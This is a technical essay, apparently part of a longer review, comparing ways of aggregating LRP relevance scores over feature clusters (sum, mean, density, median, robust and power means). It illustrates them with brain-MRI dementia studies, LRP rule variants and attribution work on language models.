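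Böhle and colleagues tested how much the rankings depended on the LRP rule. Their version of the α-β rule has a single setting, β, for how strongly negative contributions count. Setting β to 0 gives the positive-only rule, which they used for their main results. They repeated the analysis at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and checked how many of the top ten regions each pair of settings shared. The overlap was greatest for the sum, followed by density. Gain was relatively unstable, especially between distant settings. They suggest this is probably because higher values of β leave so little relevance in the controls that the ratio becomes inflated.

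It would be a mistake to read this as a win for the sum. Region sizes don't change with β, so any aggregate that mostly reflects size will look stable. An invented example makes the point:

| Region | Voxels | Mean, setting 1 | Mean, setting 2 | Sum, setting 1 | Sum, setting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 100 | 300 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 20 | 20 |
| Small | 100 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3 | 1 |

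The order of the means reverses completely when the setting changes, but the order of the sums stays the same. This stability doesn't show that the sums describe the network, because a list of the ten largest regions in the atlas would be even more stable and contain no information about the network.

The better argument for correcting for size is that the resulting lists look medically sensible. The hippocampus and amygdala, which Alzheimer's disease is known to damage, were among the regions with the highest gain, and Böhle and colleagues say that both size-corrected measures seem to fit existing research. The argument is reasonable, but it favours whichever aggregate reproduces what researchers already believe. It is also of little use for judging whether a surprising region might be a discovery or an artefact.

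### Why a plain sum works within one region

Böhle and colleagues also found that correctly classified patients with a smaller hippocampus, a physical sign of the disease, had more relevance there. The correlation was −0.56 at β = 0 and −0.36 at β = 1. We can't use these figures to choose between the sum and the mean, because both give the same correlation.

The reason is easiest to see in a study that used only the sum. Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021), in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, trained a network on 663 scans and added up the positive relevance inside the hippocampus. They had first warped every scan to a common template, so one atlas mask, with the same n voxels, served for everyone. Each person's sum is therefore n times that person's mean. Multiplying a variable by a positive constant doesn't affect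 its correlation with anything else:

$$\operatorname{corr}(nX, Y) = \operatorname{corr}(X, Y).$$

Here $X$ is mean relevance and $Y$ is hippocampal volume. Everyone has the same mask, but volume still varies between people because the processed scans record how much each person's tissue had to stretch or shrink to fit the template. The same argument applies to gain, which divides everyone's sum by the same control average.

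The correlation was −0.87 in one of the validation groups. Across ten models trained on different parts of the training data, it ranged from −0.88 to −0.44, with a median of −0.84. So retraining the network could change the result a lot, but switching from the sum to the mean would not have changed it.

Correlations also allow a comparison between regions of different sizes, because each region's size drops out of its own correlation. For example, hippocampal volume had a correlation of only −0.62 with relevance summed over the whole brain, and this needs no size correction either. The choice of aggregate matters again when someone ranks the regions by relevance.

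### How density spread

Eitel, Soehler and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI*, also used the mean for each region. Their LRP rule kept negative relevance, and they picked 30 regions to display by adding the absolute values of the means for patients and controls. This allows regions with strongly negative means to be selected, but the mean still dilutes relevance concentrated in a small part of a region. Multiple sclerosis often appears as small lesions in white matter. If all of a region's relevance is in a lesion that fills a tenth of it, the regional mean is a tenth of the lesion's mean.

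In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) adopted density because Böhle and colleagues had found that sums were linked to region size. They argue that a little relevance spread over a large area may be statistical noise, while a concentrated patch could be a sign of real structural change.

The argument is sound for noise, but a real effect that is weak and widespread can produce the same density, and cluster C would look the same in both cases. Density therefore suits a disease that starts in small, well-defined structures better than one that thins the whole cortex slightly.

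Klingenberg and colleagues trained 50 models and found the highest densities in areas such as the hippocampus, the amygdala and the nearby entorhinal area. They had chosen most of the regions because the disease was known to affect them, so a high density there is a weak test. The motor cortex is a better one. They included it for comparison because the disease reaches it late, and its density was among the lowest.

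Their results also show that density doesn't correct for the size of the network's output. Density was consistently higher in women than in men across the regions, which they attribute to the network's higher output for women. A larger output means more relevance to distribute among the voxels. Dividing each region's share of the relevance by its share of the voxels would correct for this.

A fixed atlas can also assign relevance to the wrong region. One man in the study had an unusually high relevance density in the cingulate gyrus, a fold of cortex near the middle of the brain. His ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, were so enlarged that they extended past their borders in the atlas. Klingenberg and colleagues think that the network correctly picked out the edge of the ventricles and that the atlas assigned this relevance to the neighbouring region.

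Errors like this are worse for small regions because a larger share of their voxels lie near a border. In a cube with edges of 10 voxels, 49% of the voxels are on the surface, compared with 14% in a cube with edges of 40 voxels. If relevance lands one voxel away from where it belongs, a small region can gain or lose a large part of its density, while a large one hardly changes.

### Mean, sum and maximum side by side

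In *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*, Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024) summarised relevance by brain region in three ways. They trained networks on scans from 854 people with dementia and 854 matched controls, and averaged the relevance maps of the 697 patients whom the networks classified correctly. They compared this average map, region by region, with a reference map compiled from earlier research on dementia. The main figure plots the mean for each region. The supplement repeats the plot with sums and maxima because, they write, it is "non-trivial" to determine which aggregate gives the most understandable picture.

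Plotting all three is a good precaution, but the plots don't provide equally strong evidence. Unlike a plot of means, a plot of one map's sums against another's can make the maps appear to agree even if their densities are unrelated. Region size increases both sums, so large regions move towards the top right and small ones towards the bottom left.

A region's maximum score also depends on its size, though less strongly. Suppose one voxel in a thousand has a very high score by chance. A region of 100 voxels has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such voxel, while a region of 10,000 voxels is almost certain to.

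Ranked by mean relevance, the top regions in both maps were the nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the parahippocampal gyrus. The hippocampus wasn't among them, which surprised Leonardsen and colleagues because it usually features in such studies. They suspect that the network detects gaps around shrunken structures and that its filters cover an area larger than the structure itself, so LRP may place relevance next to a region instead of inside it. If they are right, the rank of the nucleus accumbens calls for caution, because the region is so small that a little relevance from a neighbouring structure could raise its mean considerably. Nor could any aggregate reliably recover the hippocampus's share, because some of its relevance would be outside the mask.

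They ran LRP on each person's scan and then warped the relevance map to fit a common template, which can also change a cluster's sum. Suppose the warping stretches a shrunken hippocampus to twice as many voxels. Ordinary interpolation fills the new voxels with values similar to their neighbours', so the mean stays about the same but the sum roughly doubles. In the split in cluster B, by contrast, the two halves shared the original relevance. A sum over a warped map is therefore not an exact share of the output unless the software also rescales the values for the change in volume. Dyrba and colleagues avoided this problem by warping the scans before giving them to the network.

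### Does the evidence favour density?

Density was still in use in November 2025, when Singh, Brima and colleagues published *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*. They pooled 3,253 scans, used software to divide each person's brain into 100 regions, and calculated the relevance density of each region. They then summarised relevance for larger units such as lobes and hemispheres. Their stated reason for using density is that earlier work (they cite two papers from 2019) found it better associated with disease features than the sum or other aggregates.

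The comparison by Böhle and colleagues gives limited support for correcting for cluster size. The stability test favoured the sum, for reasons that have little to do with disease, and the correlations with hippocampal volume are the same for the sum and the size-corrected density. The remaining support is that the size-corrected rankings fit what was already known about Alzheimer's disease, which is a judgement about plausibility and not a measured difference in association.

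The other paper is a study led by Eitel on the robustness of attribution methods. According to Dyrba and colleagues, Eitel's team trained ten models on the same data and found that LRP and guided backpropagation gave the most consistent maps of the five methods compared. This helps with choosing an attribution method, but not with deciding whether to take a sum or a mean afterwards.

Singh and colleagues' results don't settle the question either. They grouped participants by their regional values and checked how well the groups matched the diagnoses, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Relevance densities alone scored 0.39, measurements of brain volume and cortical thickness scored 0.32, and all three together scored 0.43. The densities evidently contain useful information about the diagnosis, but we would need the same test with sums to know whether dividing by volume helped.

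The result of that test isn't obvious, because Singh and colleagues also standardised every value. They subtracted the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and brain size, scanned at the same scanner strength, then divided by the spread among healthy people. If a region had the same volume in everyone, this step would cancel the volume, and the results would be identical either way. Sums and densities differ only because the software outlines each person's regions individually.

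Individual outlines avoid the problem of the enlarged ventricles, but they make density depend on the size of each person's region. Suppose two people each have 30 units of relevance in the hippocampus, whose volume is 3.0 ml in one and 2.4 ml in the other. The densities are 10 and 12.5 units per ml. The second is 25% higher only because that hippocampus is smaller, and a small hippocampus is a sign of Alzheimer's disease. Density could therefore be more strongly associated with the disease than the sum is, even if the relevance scores added no information beyond volume. A fair comparison would have to check whether each aggregate still predicts the diagnosis after adjusting for the region's volume.

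### Scoring a group directly

Outside work on LRP, Plagwitz, Brenner and colleagues argued in *Supporting AI-Explainability by Analyzing Feature Subsets in a Machine Learning Model* (2022) that a sum of feature-importance scores overrates groups with many features, while a mean or median underrates them. One of their reasons is that some scoring methods, particularly those based on decision trees, tend to give a little importance to features that carry hardly any information. These small scores add up in a large group, but they also pull down its mean.

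Their argument concerns importance scores for a whole model, so it needs some adjustment for LRP. LRP gives a score of zero to any feature the network ignores, so adding such features to a group does not change its sum. If the network uses an uninformative feature, that feature's relevance counts towards the sum, which is correct if the question is where this particular output came from. Their complaint about the mean applies to LRP without adjustment, as the 45 zeros in cluster B show.

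Their other reason applies to permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the test cases and measures how much accuracy the model loses. The other features stay intact, so if two features carry the same information, the model can often predict well using either one, and each may score close to zero. The sum of their scores would then be small, even if losing both features would ruin the predictions.

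Plagwitz and colleagues therefore shuffle all the features in a group together and measure the loss in accuracy, which gives one score for the group without adding or averaging feature scores. (A later section compares aggregates with tests of this kind.) They tried it on brain scans of 403 people, using a support vector classifier, a simpler model than a deep network. They averaged the voxels in each brain region into a small number of features, ranging from 13 for the cerebral white matter to 1 for the brain stem, with 4 for the cerebral cortex.

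The cortex mattered most for predicting Alzheimer's disease and whether someone was over 50, despite having fewer than a third as many features as the white matter. For predicting sex, the white matter mattered most and the cortex hardly at all. If the scores had depended only on the number of features, the order would have been the same for all three tasks. The hippocampus, with only two features, helped to predict Alzheimer's disease but not age or sex.

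A large group can still score highly in this test, but only if the model loses accuracy without it. The score is based on accuracy over many cases, so it doesn't show what share of one patient's prediction came from the hippocampus. Plagwitz and colleagues also point out that the method needs each feature to belong to only one group. A convolutional network that works directly on the scan computes its features from patches of tissue that can cross the borders between regions, so the method doesn't apply to the networks in any of the LRP studies above.

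## When does the mean mislead, and when does the median?

One feature's score can account for almost all of a cluster's mean without affecting its median. Statisticians describe this difference using a score's influence, which is how far the aggregate moves when that score changes. They also use the aggregate's breakdown point, which is the smallest share of the scores that would have to be wrong to move it arbitrarily far.

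If one of n scores changes by d, the sum changes by d and the mean by d/n. A single bad score can therefore move either one by any amount, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n. Suppose a numerical error changes one of cluster A's scores from 0.4 to 20. A's mean then rises from 0.4 to 4.3. The same error in one of cluster C's forty scores raises C's mean from 0.1 to 0.6.

The median resists until about half of the scores are wrong. Its breakdown point is

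$$\frac{\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor}{n},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If two of A's scores become 20, the median is still 0.4, but with three it is 20. C's median can withstand 19 such errors but not 20.

A high breakdown point limits how far a few errors can move the median, but a change in one score can still make it jump. D's middle score is 0.2, with wide gaps on both sides. If it rose to 5.0, the median would jump from 0.2 to 2.2, while the mean would rise only to 1.16. The median can jump in the same way in clusters with many zeros. The scores (0, 0, 0, 3, 3) have a median of 0 and a mean of 1.2. If one more feature becomes active, giving (0, 0, 3, 3, 3), the median jumps to 3 and the mean rises to 1.8.

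### Why the extreme score may be the explanation

Cluster B has a mean of 0.6, but four of its five features score 0 and the other scores 3.0. A reader who sees only the mean might imagine five moderately relevant features. B's median is 0, so a researcher who used medians to decide which clusters to examine would skip B and miss a feature that accounts for 30% of the output.

Robust statistics, which studies aggregates like the median, usually treats an extreme value as contamination. Suppose five thermometers in one room read 20.0, 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and 202 degrees. The room has one temperature, and the last reading probably has a misplaced decimal point. The median of 20.2 is a good estimate of that temperature, while the mean of 56.5 is useless.

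Relevance scores are different because each feature in a cluster makes its own contribution. The scores aren't repeated measurements of one quantity, so B has no true value that the 3.0 could have missed. Relevance is also often sparse, with a few features accounting for most of it. In that case the extreme score may be the explanation we are looking for, and an aggregate designed to resist extreme scores will discard it.

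Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, provide some evidence of sparsity. They took handwritten digits that a network had classified correctly, kept the 5% of pixels with the largest absolute scores, and blacked out the rest. The network still classified more than 98% of the digits in each category correctly. Digits are an easy case, since most of the image is background. On photographs of cats and dogs, the network was 98% accurate with the whole image and 81% accurate with the 15% of inputs that scored highest, where guessing would give about 50%. (An input here is one colour channel of one pixel.)

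These tests show that a few inputs can be enough for a prediction, not that all the others scored zero. But if a cluster covers a whole region of an image and the network needs only a small part of it, the median may well be close to zero. The median then describes a typical pixel correctly but is a poor measure of the region's importance.

### Trimmed, winsorised and Huber means

Several aggregates are compromises between the mean and the median. A trimmed mean drops the same number of scores from each end and averages the rest. If we drop B's highest and lowest scores, three zeros remain, so the trimmed mean is also 0.

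A winsorised mean replaces the most extreme scores with less extreme ones, so the number of scores stays the same. If we winsorise one score at each end, the highest takes the value of the second highest, and the lowest takes the value of the second lowest. B's 3.0 becomes 0, and the winsorised mean is 0.

The Huber mean reduces the pull of distant scores without removing it. It is the value m that solves

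$$\sum_i \psi_k(r_i - m) = 0,$$

where $\psi_k(u)$ equals $u$ if $u$ is between $-k$ and $k$, and otherwise equals whichever of those two limits is nearer. Without the limits, the solution would be the ordinary mean. For B, each of the four zeros contributes $-m$ and the 3.0 contributes at most $k$. As long as the limit applies, $-4m + k = 0$, so $m = k/4$. With k = 1, B's Huber mean is 0.25. It would still be 0.25 if the high score were 30 instead of 3.0.

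| Aggregate | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Huber mean, k = 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Winsorised mean, one score at each end | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Trimmed mean, one score at each end | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Median | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The Huber mean reflects B's strong feature, but B's rank depends on k. B overtakes C when k passes 0.4, D when it passes 0.8 and A when it passes 1.6. At k = 2.4, B's Huber mean reaches its ordinary mean of 0.6.

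Statisticians often set k to a multiple of the data's spread instead of choosing it by hand. A common robust measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the scores' distances from their median. For B the distances are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.0, so the MAD and k are both 0, and the Huber mean falls back to the median. Setting k this way therefore fails on sparse clusters like B, where we would want a compromise between the mean and the median.

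Symmetric trimming also drops the most negative scores, which can matter too. When Nyiri and Gibaru restored the inputs of the cat and dog photographs from the highest score to the lowest, accuracy rose sharply after 80% of the inputs had been restored. They conclude that inputs with negative scores also seem to be significant.

All these robust aggregates are also no longer guaranteed to add up to the output when multiplied by the cluster sizes. The ordinary means give the full 10, but the trimmed means give only 6.7, mostly because they leave out B's 3.0.

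### How division creates extreme scores

Some extreme scores are errors, which gives some reason to use robust aggregates. The basic LRP rule can produce such scores because it divides by the sum of the contributions a unit receives, which can be close to zero even when the individual contributions are large. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 2.0 and −1.9. They sum to 0.1, so the rule passes back 2.0/0.1 = 20 and −1.9/0.1 = −19.

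These scores still add up to 1. If both inputs are in the same cluster, the cluster's sum is unaffected and its mean is only 1/n higher. The distortion is greater if the inputs are in different clusters, because one cluster gains 20 and the other loses 19. The maximum and the sum of absolute values are unreliable in either case.

Adding ε = 0.1 to the denominator doubles it to 0.2. The scores become 10 and −9.5, which are less extreme but add up to only 0.5, so half of the relevance is gone. Other rules limit the scores without this loss:

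| Rule | Contribution of 2.0 | Contribution of −1.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20.00 | −19.00 | 1.00 |
| Basic with ε = 0.1 | 10.00 | −9.50 | 0.50 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | 4.17 | −3.17 | 1.00 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 1.90 | −0.90 | 1.00 |
| α-β rule, α = 2 and β = −1 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Positive contributions only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

One reason a unit can have much more relevance than its contributions add up to is that the later layers respond strongly to it. If the network's output is 10 times the unit's, a unit with an output of 0.1 has a relevance of 1. In a ReLU network without biases, this is the only way the basic rule can produce such scores, because the relevance it assigns always equals the input times the slope.

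The other reason is a bias. Suppose the unit has a bias of 0.9, so its output is 2.0 − 1.9 + 0.9 = 1.0, and the network's output equals the unit's. If the denominator includes the bias, the scores are 2.0 and −1.9, and the remaining 0.9 goes to the bias. If the denominator leaves out the bias, as in Nyiri and Gibaru's version of the rule, the scores are 20 and −19.

Errors of this kind can also multiply from layer to layer. When Nyiri and Gibaru applied the ε version to ResNet50, a deep image classifier, repeated division by small numbers produced values too large for the computer to represent. To prevent this, they had to set ε above 1, a value they considered too large, and the resulting scores were poor.

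### What recent LRP variants do about extremes

Nyiri and Gibaru's own rule, Relative LRP, avoids the small denominator by multiplying each contribution by the relevance of the unit above and dividing by that unit's number of inputs. In the example, the two inputs receive 2.0 × 1/2 = 1.0 and −1.9 × 1/2 = −0.95. On the cat and dog photographs, this rule gave the 81% accuracy mentioned above, while the next best LRP rule reached 62% with the same share of inputs.

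The scores from Relative LRP no longer sum to the output, so Nyiri and Gibaru describe conservation as holding up to a factor. Rescaling the scores restores the total but not their original meaning. In the small network from the first section, the rescaled scores are 3.18 for x1 and 1.82 for x2, while the basic rule gives 5 and 0. Relative LRP gives the routes through h1 three times as much extra weight as the routes through h2, because h1's total is 3 and h2's is 1. This weighting keeps units with small totals from dominating, but it also gives x2 more than a third of the relevance even though the output doesn't depend on x2.

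Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, calculated how extreme relevance scores can become under different rules. If the output is scaled to 1, the positive-only rule gives scores that are never negative and never add up to more than 1, so no feature or cluster can score higher than the output, whatever the network's weights. The γ-rule has a similar guarantee only when γ is large enough, because a small γ can leave a denominator near zero.

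The α-β rule also limits the scores regardless of the size of the weights, but these limits grow quickly with depth. With α = 2 and β = −1, the positive scores can add up to at most 2 after one layer and 32 after three, while the negative scores can reach −1 after one layer and −16 after three.

These limits matter when researchers repeat an explanation on slightly altered copies of an input and average the results. A standard inequality gives the number of copies that is always enough:

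$$m = \frac{w^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

Here $w$ is the width of the range of possible scores, $t$ is the error we can accept, and $\delta$ is the probability of a larger error. For an error of 0.1 and a probability of 5%, the positive-only rule needs 185 copies. A cluster's sum has the same range, so it needs the same number. For the α-β rule with three layers, the range is 48 wide and the formula gives about 425,000 copies. This makes the guarantee impractical for that rule, although real scores usually stay well within the worst-case range.

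Binder and colleagues also measured how quickly the averages converge. They made copies of each of 1,000 photographs, altered with noise or colour changes, averaged the scores over two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 copies, and calculated the distance between the two averages. For squared gradients, which measure sensitivity, the typical distance was 69 to about 78,000 times as large as for the α-β and positive-only rules.

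Most of that gap arises because gradients are larger numbers. When Binder and colleagues scaled every average map to the same overall length, the ratios fell to between 0.9 and 5.1. The positive-only rule still had a clear advantage, with ratios of at least 2.1, but α = 2 was sometimes slightly worse than the gradient.

They divided each map by the square root of the sum of its squared scores rather than by its maximum, because dividing by the maximum lets a single outlier affect every other score. For example, a spurious maximum of 20 would turn a genuine 3.0 into 0.15. Their method is less sensitive to one score in a large map, but the problem remains in a sparse one. B has only one nonzero score, so both methods divide by 3.0.

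Unlike a trimmed mean, pruned LRP removes the scores closest to zero and keeps the extremes. Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, regard the many weak scores as noise. In each hidden layer, their method removes the smallest positive scores, up to a chosen share of the total. It does the same for the negative scores, then redistributes the removed relevance among the remaining units. The simpler of their two versions multiplies the remaining scores by a constant to keep the total the same.

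If clusters A to D were in a hidden layer, their positive scores would total 14. C's forty scores would contribute 4.0 of that, or just under 29%. Pruning with a limit of 29% would remove all of C and multiply the other positive scores by 1.4. With no limit on the negative side, D would keep its −4.0.

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum before pruning | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
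| Sum after pruning | 2.8 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |

C falls from first place to last, and D's sum triples. Neither change is visible in the perfect total. Pruning makes sense if C's weak scores are noise, but it removes a real effect if they aren't.

On photographs with outlined objects, pruning less than 20% of the relevance per layer made explanations much sparser and put noticeably more of the relevance inside the outlines, but with heavier pruning that share fell again. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues also removed pixels in order of relevance and measured how quickly the class score dropped. Pruned LRP did slightly worse than ordinary LRP in most settings, mainly because of the less relevant pixels. This suggests that some of the weak scores contained information.

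Their second version reruns LRP with the pruned units switched off. It stays closer to ordinary LRP, but it can reverse the sign of a unit's relevance because the denominators change. The simpler version only multiplies scores by a positive number, so it preserves their signs and is better for comparing positive and negative relevance afterwards.

### Telling a strong feature from an artefact

The most direct approach is to investigate an extreme score before choosing an aggregate that hides or highlights it. Repeating the explanation with other LRP rules is one check that takes little compute. In the example above, the score of 20 fell to about 2 under the α-β rule and to 1 under the positive-only rule. By contrast, if a unit's contributions are 3.0 and 0.1, the basic, γ and positive-only rules all give the first input 97% of the relevance.

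The rules measure different things, so their exact values needn't match. Whether the feature stays near the top of the ranking is more informative. The methods compared must also be able to disagree, which rules out comparing the basic rule with input times gradient on a ReLU network without biases, where both give the same scores.

A slight change in the input can also reverse the signs of the scores. In the unit with a bias of 0.9, suppose the negative contribution moves from −1.95 to −2.05. The output falls only from 0.95 to 0.85, but if the denominator leaves out the bias, the scores change from 38 and −37 to −34 and 35. Scores this unstable are a poor basis for ranking a cluster. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues measure this instability by sampling inputs close to the original and finding the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input.

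A median over scores is also easiest to justify for repeated runs. Suppose one feature scores 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 and 40 on five nearly identical copies of an input. These are repeated measurements of almost the same quantity, like the thermometer readings, so the median of 3.0 is a sensible summary, while the single score of 40 pulls the mean up to 10.4. We can take each feature's median over the runs, then add up those medians across the cluster. This protects against a numerical error in one run without discarding B's strong feature, provided that the feature is strong in most runs. The medians won't add up exactly to the output, so the total needs checking.

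The strongest of these checks is to remove the feature and run the network again. The two explanations for scores of 20 and −19 give different results:

| Input removed | Score | Effect with a bias of 0.9 | Effect when the output is 10 times the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of 2.0 | 20 | Output falls by 1.0 | Output falls by 1.0 |
| Contribution of −1.9 | −19 | Output rises by 1.9 | Output rises by 19.0 |

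With the bias, the scores of 20 and −19 are both far too large. Without it, the score of −19 accurately describes the effect of removing that input. The score of 20 is too large in both networks because ReLU stops the unit from going below zero. A cutoff based on size alone would treat all these cases the same way.

Like permutation importance, removal can miss a feature whose information is also available elsewhere. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, found that changing one feature inside a language model rarely moved the output much, as earlier researchers had also reported, because several features share each concept. A large effect is therefore good evidence that a score is genuine, but a small effect doesn't prove that it is an artefact. (The section after next deals with removing whole clusters.)

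### Using the median as a baseline

The median can also help find extreme scores instead of hiding them. Circuit-Diff, published in September 2026, looks for the features that a language model uses to recall a fact. Friedman and Song edit one fact in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, for example so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They draw an attribution graph before and after the edit and look for the nodes that changed most.

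Friedman and Song also use the word "influence", but for the share of the answer's attribution that flows through a node. One of the scores they tried compares the change in a node's influence, $\Delta I_n$, with the typical change in the graph:

$$z_n = \frac{|\Delta I_n| - \operatorname{median}(|\Delta I|)}{\operatorname{MAD}(|\Delta I|)}.$$

Suppose five nodes change by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50. The median is 0.02 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 0.01. The last node is 0.48 above the median, and dividing by the MAD gives it a score of 48. The usual alternative is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, but the outlier raises both, so the same node scores only 2. With five values, that score can never exceed 2, however extreme the outlier. The median works better here because it describes the ordinary nodes, so the unusual one stands out.

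However, the method has trouble with sparse data. B's MAD is 0, so the formula would divide by zero. Friedman and Song prevent this by keeping the denominator at or above 10⁻¹², but then B's score of 3.0 gets a value of 3 trillion, and a score of 0.001 in its place would get a billion. These values still rank the features within B but are useless for comparing B with another cluster. A spread calculated from the whole layer, or from the active features only, would be more informative if it isn't zero.

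In tests on 12 edits, this score did no better than Friedman and Song's default, which multiplies the change in influence by the relative change in activation. They explain that the relative change in activation is at its maximum for nearly every node, so it hardly affects the ranking. The score $z_n$ ranks the nodes in the same order as $|\Delta I_n|$, because it subtracts the same median from every node and divides by the same MAD. The baseline is useful for deciding how large a change must be to count as unusual, or for comparing graphs.

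Friedman and Song's main threshold comes from control prompts instead. They measure how much activations change on prompts about related facts they didn't edit, and keep only the nodes that change by more than the 99th percentile of those changes. This reduced the share of nodes in the edited graph that counted as having appeared from 94% to 14%, and the share in the original graph that counted as having disappeared from 27% to 3%. The threshold doesn't depend on how the scores within a cluster are distributed, so it still works when most of them are zero.

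They also check whether the same feature recurs for unrelated facts. One feature was among the top 15 in 12 of 25 edits and had no clear meaning. It was where the editing method changes the model, so they suspect that it reflects the edit and not the fact. A similar check would work for LRP. If a feature has an extreme score for nearly every input, whatever the prediction, it is probably not very informative about any particular input.

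For facts phrased in several ways, the Circuit-Diff software combines a feature's scores across prompts with a power mean:

$$M_\rho = \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p=1}^{m} s_p^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

Here $s_p$ is the feature's score on prompt $p$, divided by that prompt's median score, and $m$ is the number of prompts. Setting ρ to 1 gives the ordinary mean. Friedman and Song use ρ = 1/2 to favour features that recur across prompts and ρ = 2 to favour features that are strong on any one prompt. They haven't tested which works better.

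The same formula would work on a cluster without negative scores. A's five scores of 0.4 give 0.4 at both ρ = 1/2 and ρ = 2. B's scores give 0.12 at ρ = 1/2 and 1.34 at ρ = 2, so A ranks first at ρ = 1/2 and B ranks first at ρ = 2. A trimmed mean or a median would reduce B to zero, but neither of these settings does.

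## What happens when features in a cluster push in opposite directions?

The trimmed, winsorised and Huber means all leave cluster D between 0.12 and 0.20, no higher than its ordinary mean. They limit extreme scores, but D's scores have opposite signs. The positive scores sum to 5.0 and the negative ones to −4.0, so most of this relevance disappears in a sum or a mean, an effect known as cancellation.

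### Net contribution and involvement

The sum correctly measures D's net contribution. D's features offset each other in the network itself, and together they add 1.0 to the output of 10. However, a sum of 1.0 doesn't mean that the network hardly used D. Cluster A's sum is twice as large, but four of D's features each have an absolute score at least as large as A's sum.

Sometimes cancellation removes something we don't want. The two identical columns from the first section always hold the same value v. Suppose one model gives them weights of 5 and −4, and another gives them 0.5 each. The pair's signed sum is v in both models, but its sum of absolute values is 9v in the first and v in the second, so the signed sum is the better description here.

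The two models give different outputs when the columns differ. If the columns hold 1.0 and 1.2, the first model outputs 0.2 and the second outputs 1.1. The first model's large opposing weights make it very sensitive to small gaps between the columns, and the pair's sum doesn't show this sensitivity.

Cancellation also magnifies errors. If every score could be wrong by 10% in either direction, C's sum would lie between 3.6 and 4.4, but D's could be anything from 0.1 to 1.9.

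In the extreme case, opposing scores cancel out completely when averaged. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, give the example of scores of v, v and −2v, whose mean is zero although none of the scores is. In their example, the scores come from three attribution methods applied to the same feature. To avoid this cancellation, they combine the methods by ranking features by absolute size, and they move a feature down the ranking if the methods disagree about its sign.

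A penalty makes sense there, because three methods that estimate the same feature's effect shouldn't disagree about its direction. D's scores belong to five different features, which can have opposite effects without any of the scores being wrong. Penalising D would push down a cluster that the sum already ranks last.

### What each remedy throws away

The table compares the usual remedies. The last two change the propagation rule instead of the aggregate, so their results depend on the network. For these two, we assume that all 55 features feed the output directly, with no bias and no negative activations.

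| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 9.00 | 18.00 |
| Positive total | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 14.00 |
| Negative total | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 3.33 | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| Positive contributions only | 1.43 | 2.14 | 2.86 | 3.57 | 10.00 |

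**Summing absolute values** loses both conservation and the direction of a cluster's net contribution. Reversing every sign in D would change its net contribution from 1.0 to −1.0, but its absolute sum would still be 9.0.

Taking absolute values also exaggerates the relevance of large clusters of weak features, because noise accumulates in the sum. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. C's signed sum would still be 4.0 on average, with a typical error of about 1.3. Its absolute sum would rise to about 7.2 on average, because scores that the errors push below zero would add to the sum instead of reducing it. D's absolute sum would stay at about 9.0, because most of its scores are too far from zero for the errors to change their sign.

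Song, Mueller and Manatakis (2026), in *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions*, sum absolute values specifically to prevent cancellation. Their method, COAST, looks for genes that researchers could alter to move cells from one state to another. It estimates how much each gene accounts for the change in every other gene, and gives gene $j$ the score

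$$u_j = \sum_i |\psi_{ij}|,$$

where $\psi_{ij}$ is the part of the change in gene $i$ that COAST attributes to gene $j$. The method then rescales these scores to total 100 and uses them to draw up a shortlist.

Absolute values suit this purpose better than they suit D. If one gene raises a second gene by 3 and lowers a third by 3, those are two separate changes, whereas D's opposing scores cancel because they all concern the same output. Song and colleagues also limit the noise by including only genes that differ significantly between the two states, and they recover the direction in a later step. In a test on cells with the gene B2M knocked out, B2M scored 1.58 and the next gene scored 0.062, and the later step correctly proposed lowering B2M. A study that stops at the absolute sum doesn't recover the direction, and rescaling its values to 100 doesn't turn them into shares of the output.

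Separate totals for the positive and negative scores, here 5.0 and −4.0, keep more information than any other remedy in the table. Adding them gives the signed sum, and subtracting the second from the first gives the absolute sum. Both totals also combine correctly when clusters merge. But each cluster then has two numbers, so we can't rank the clusters without deciding how to weigh support against opposition.

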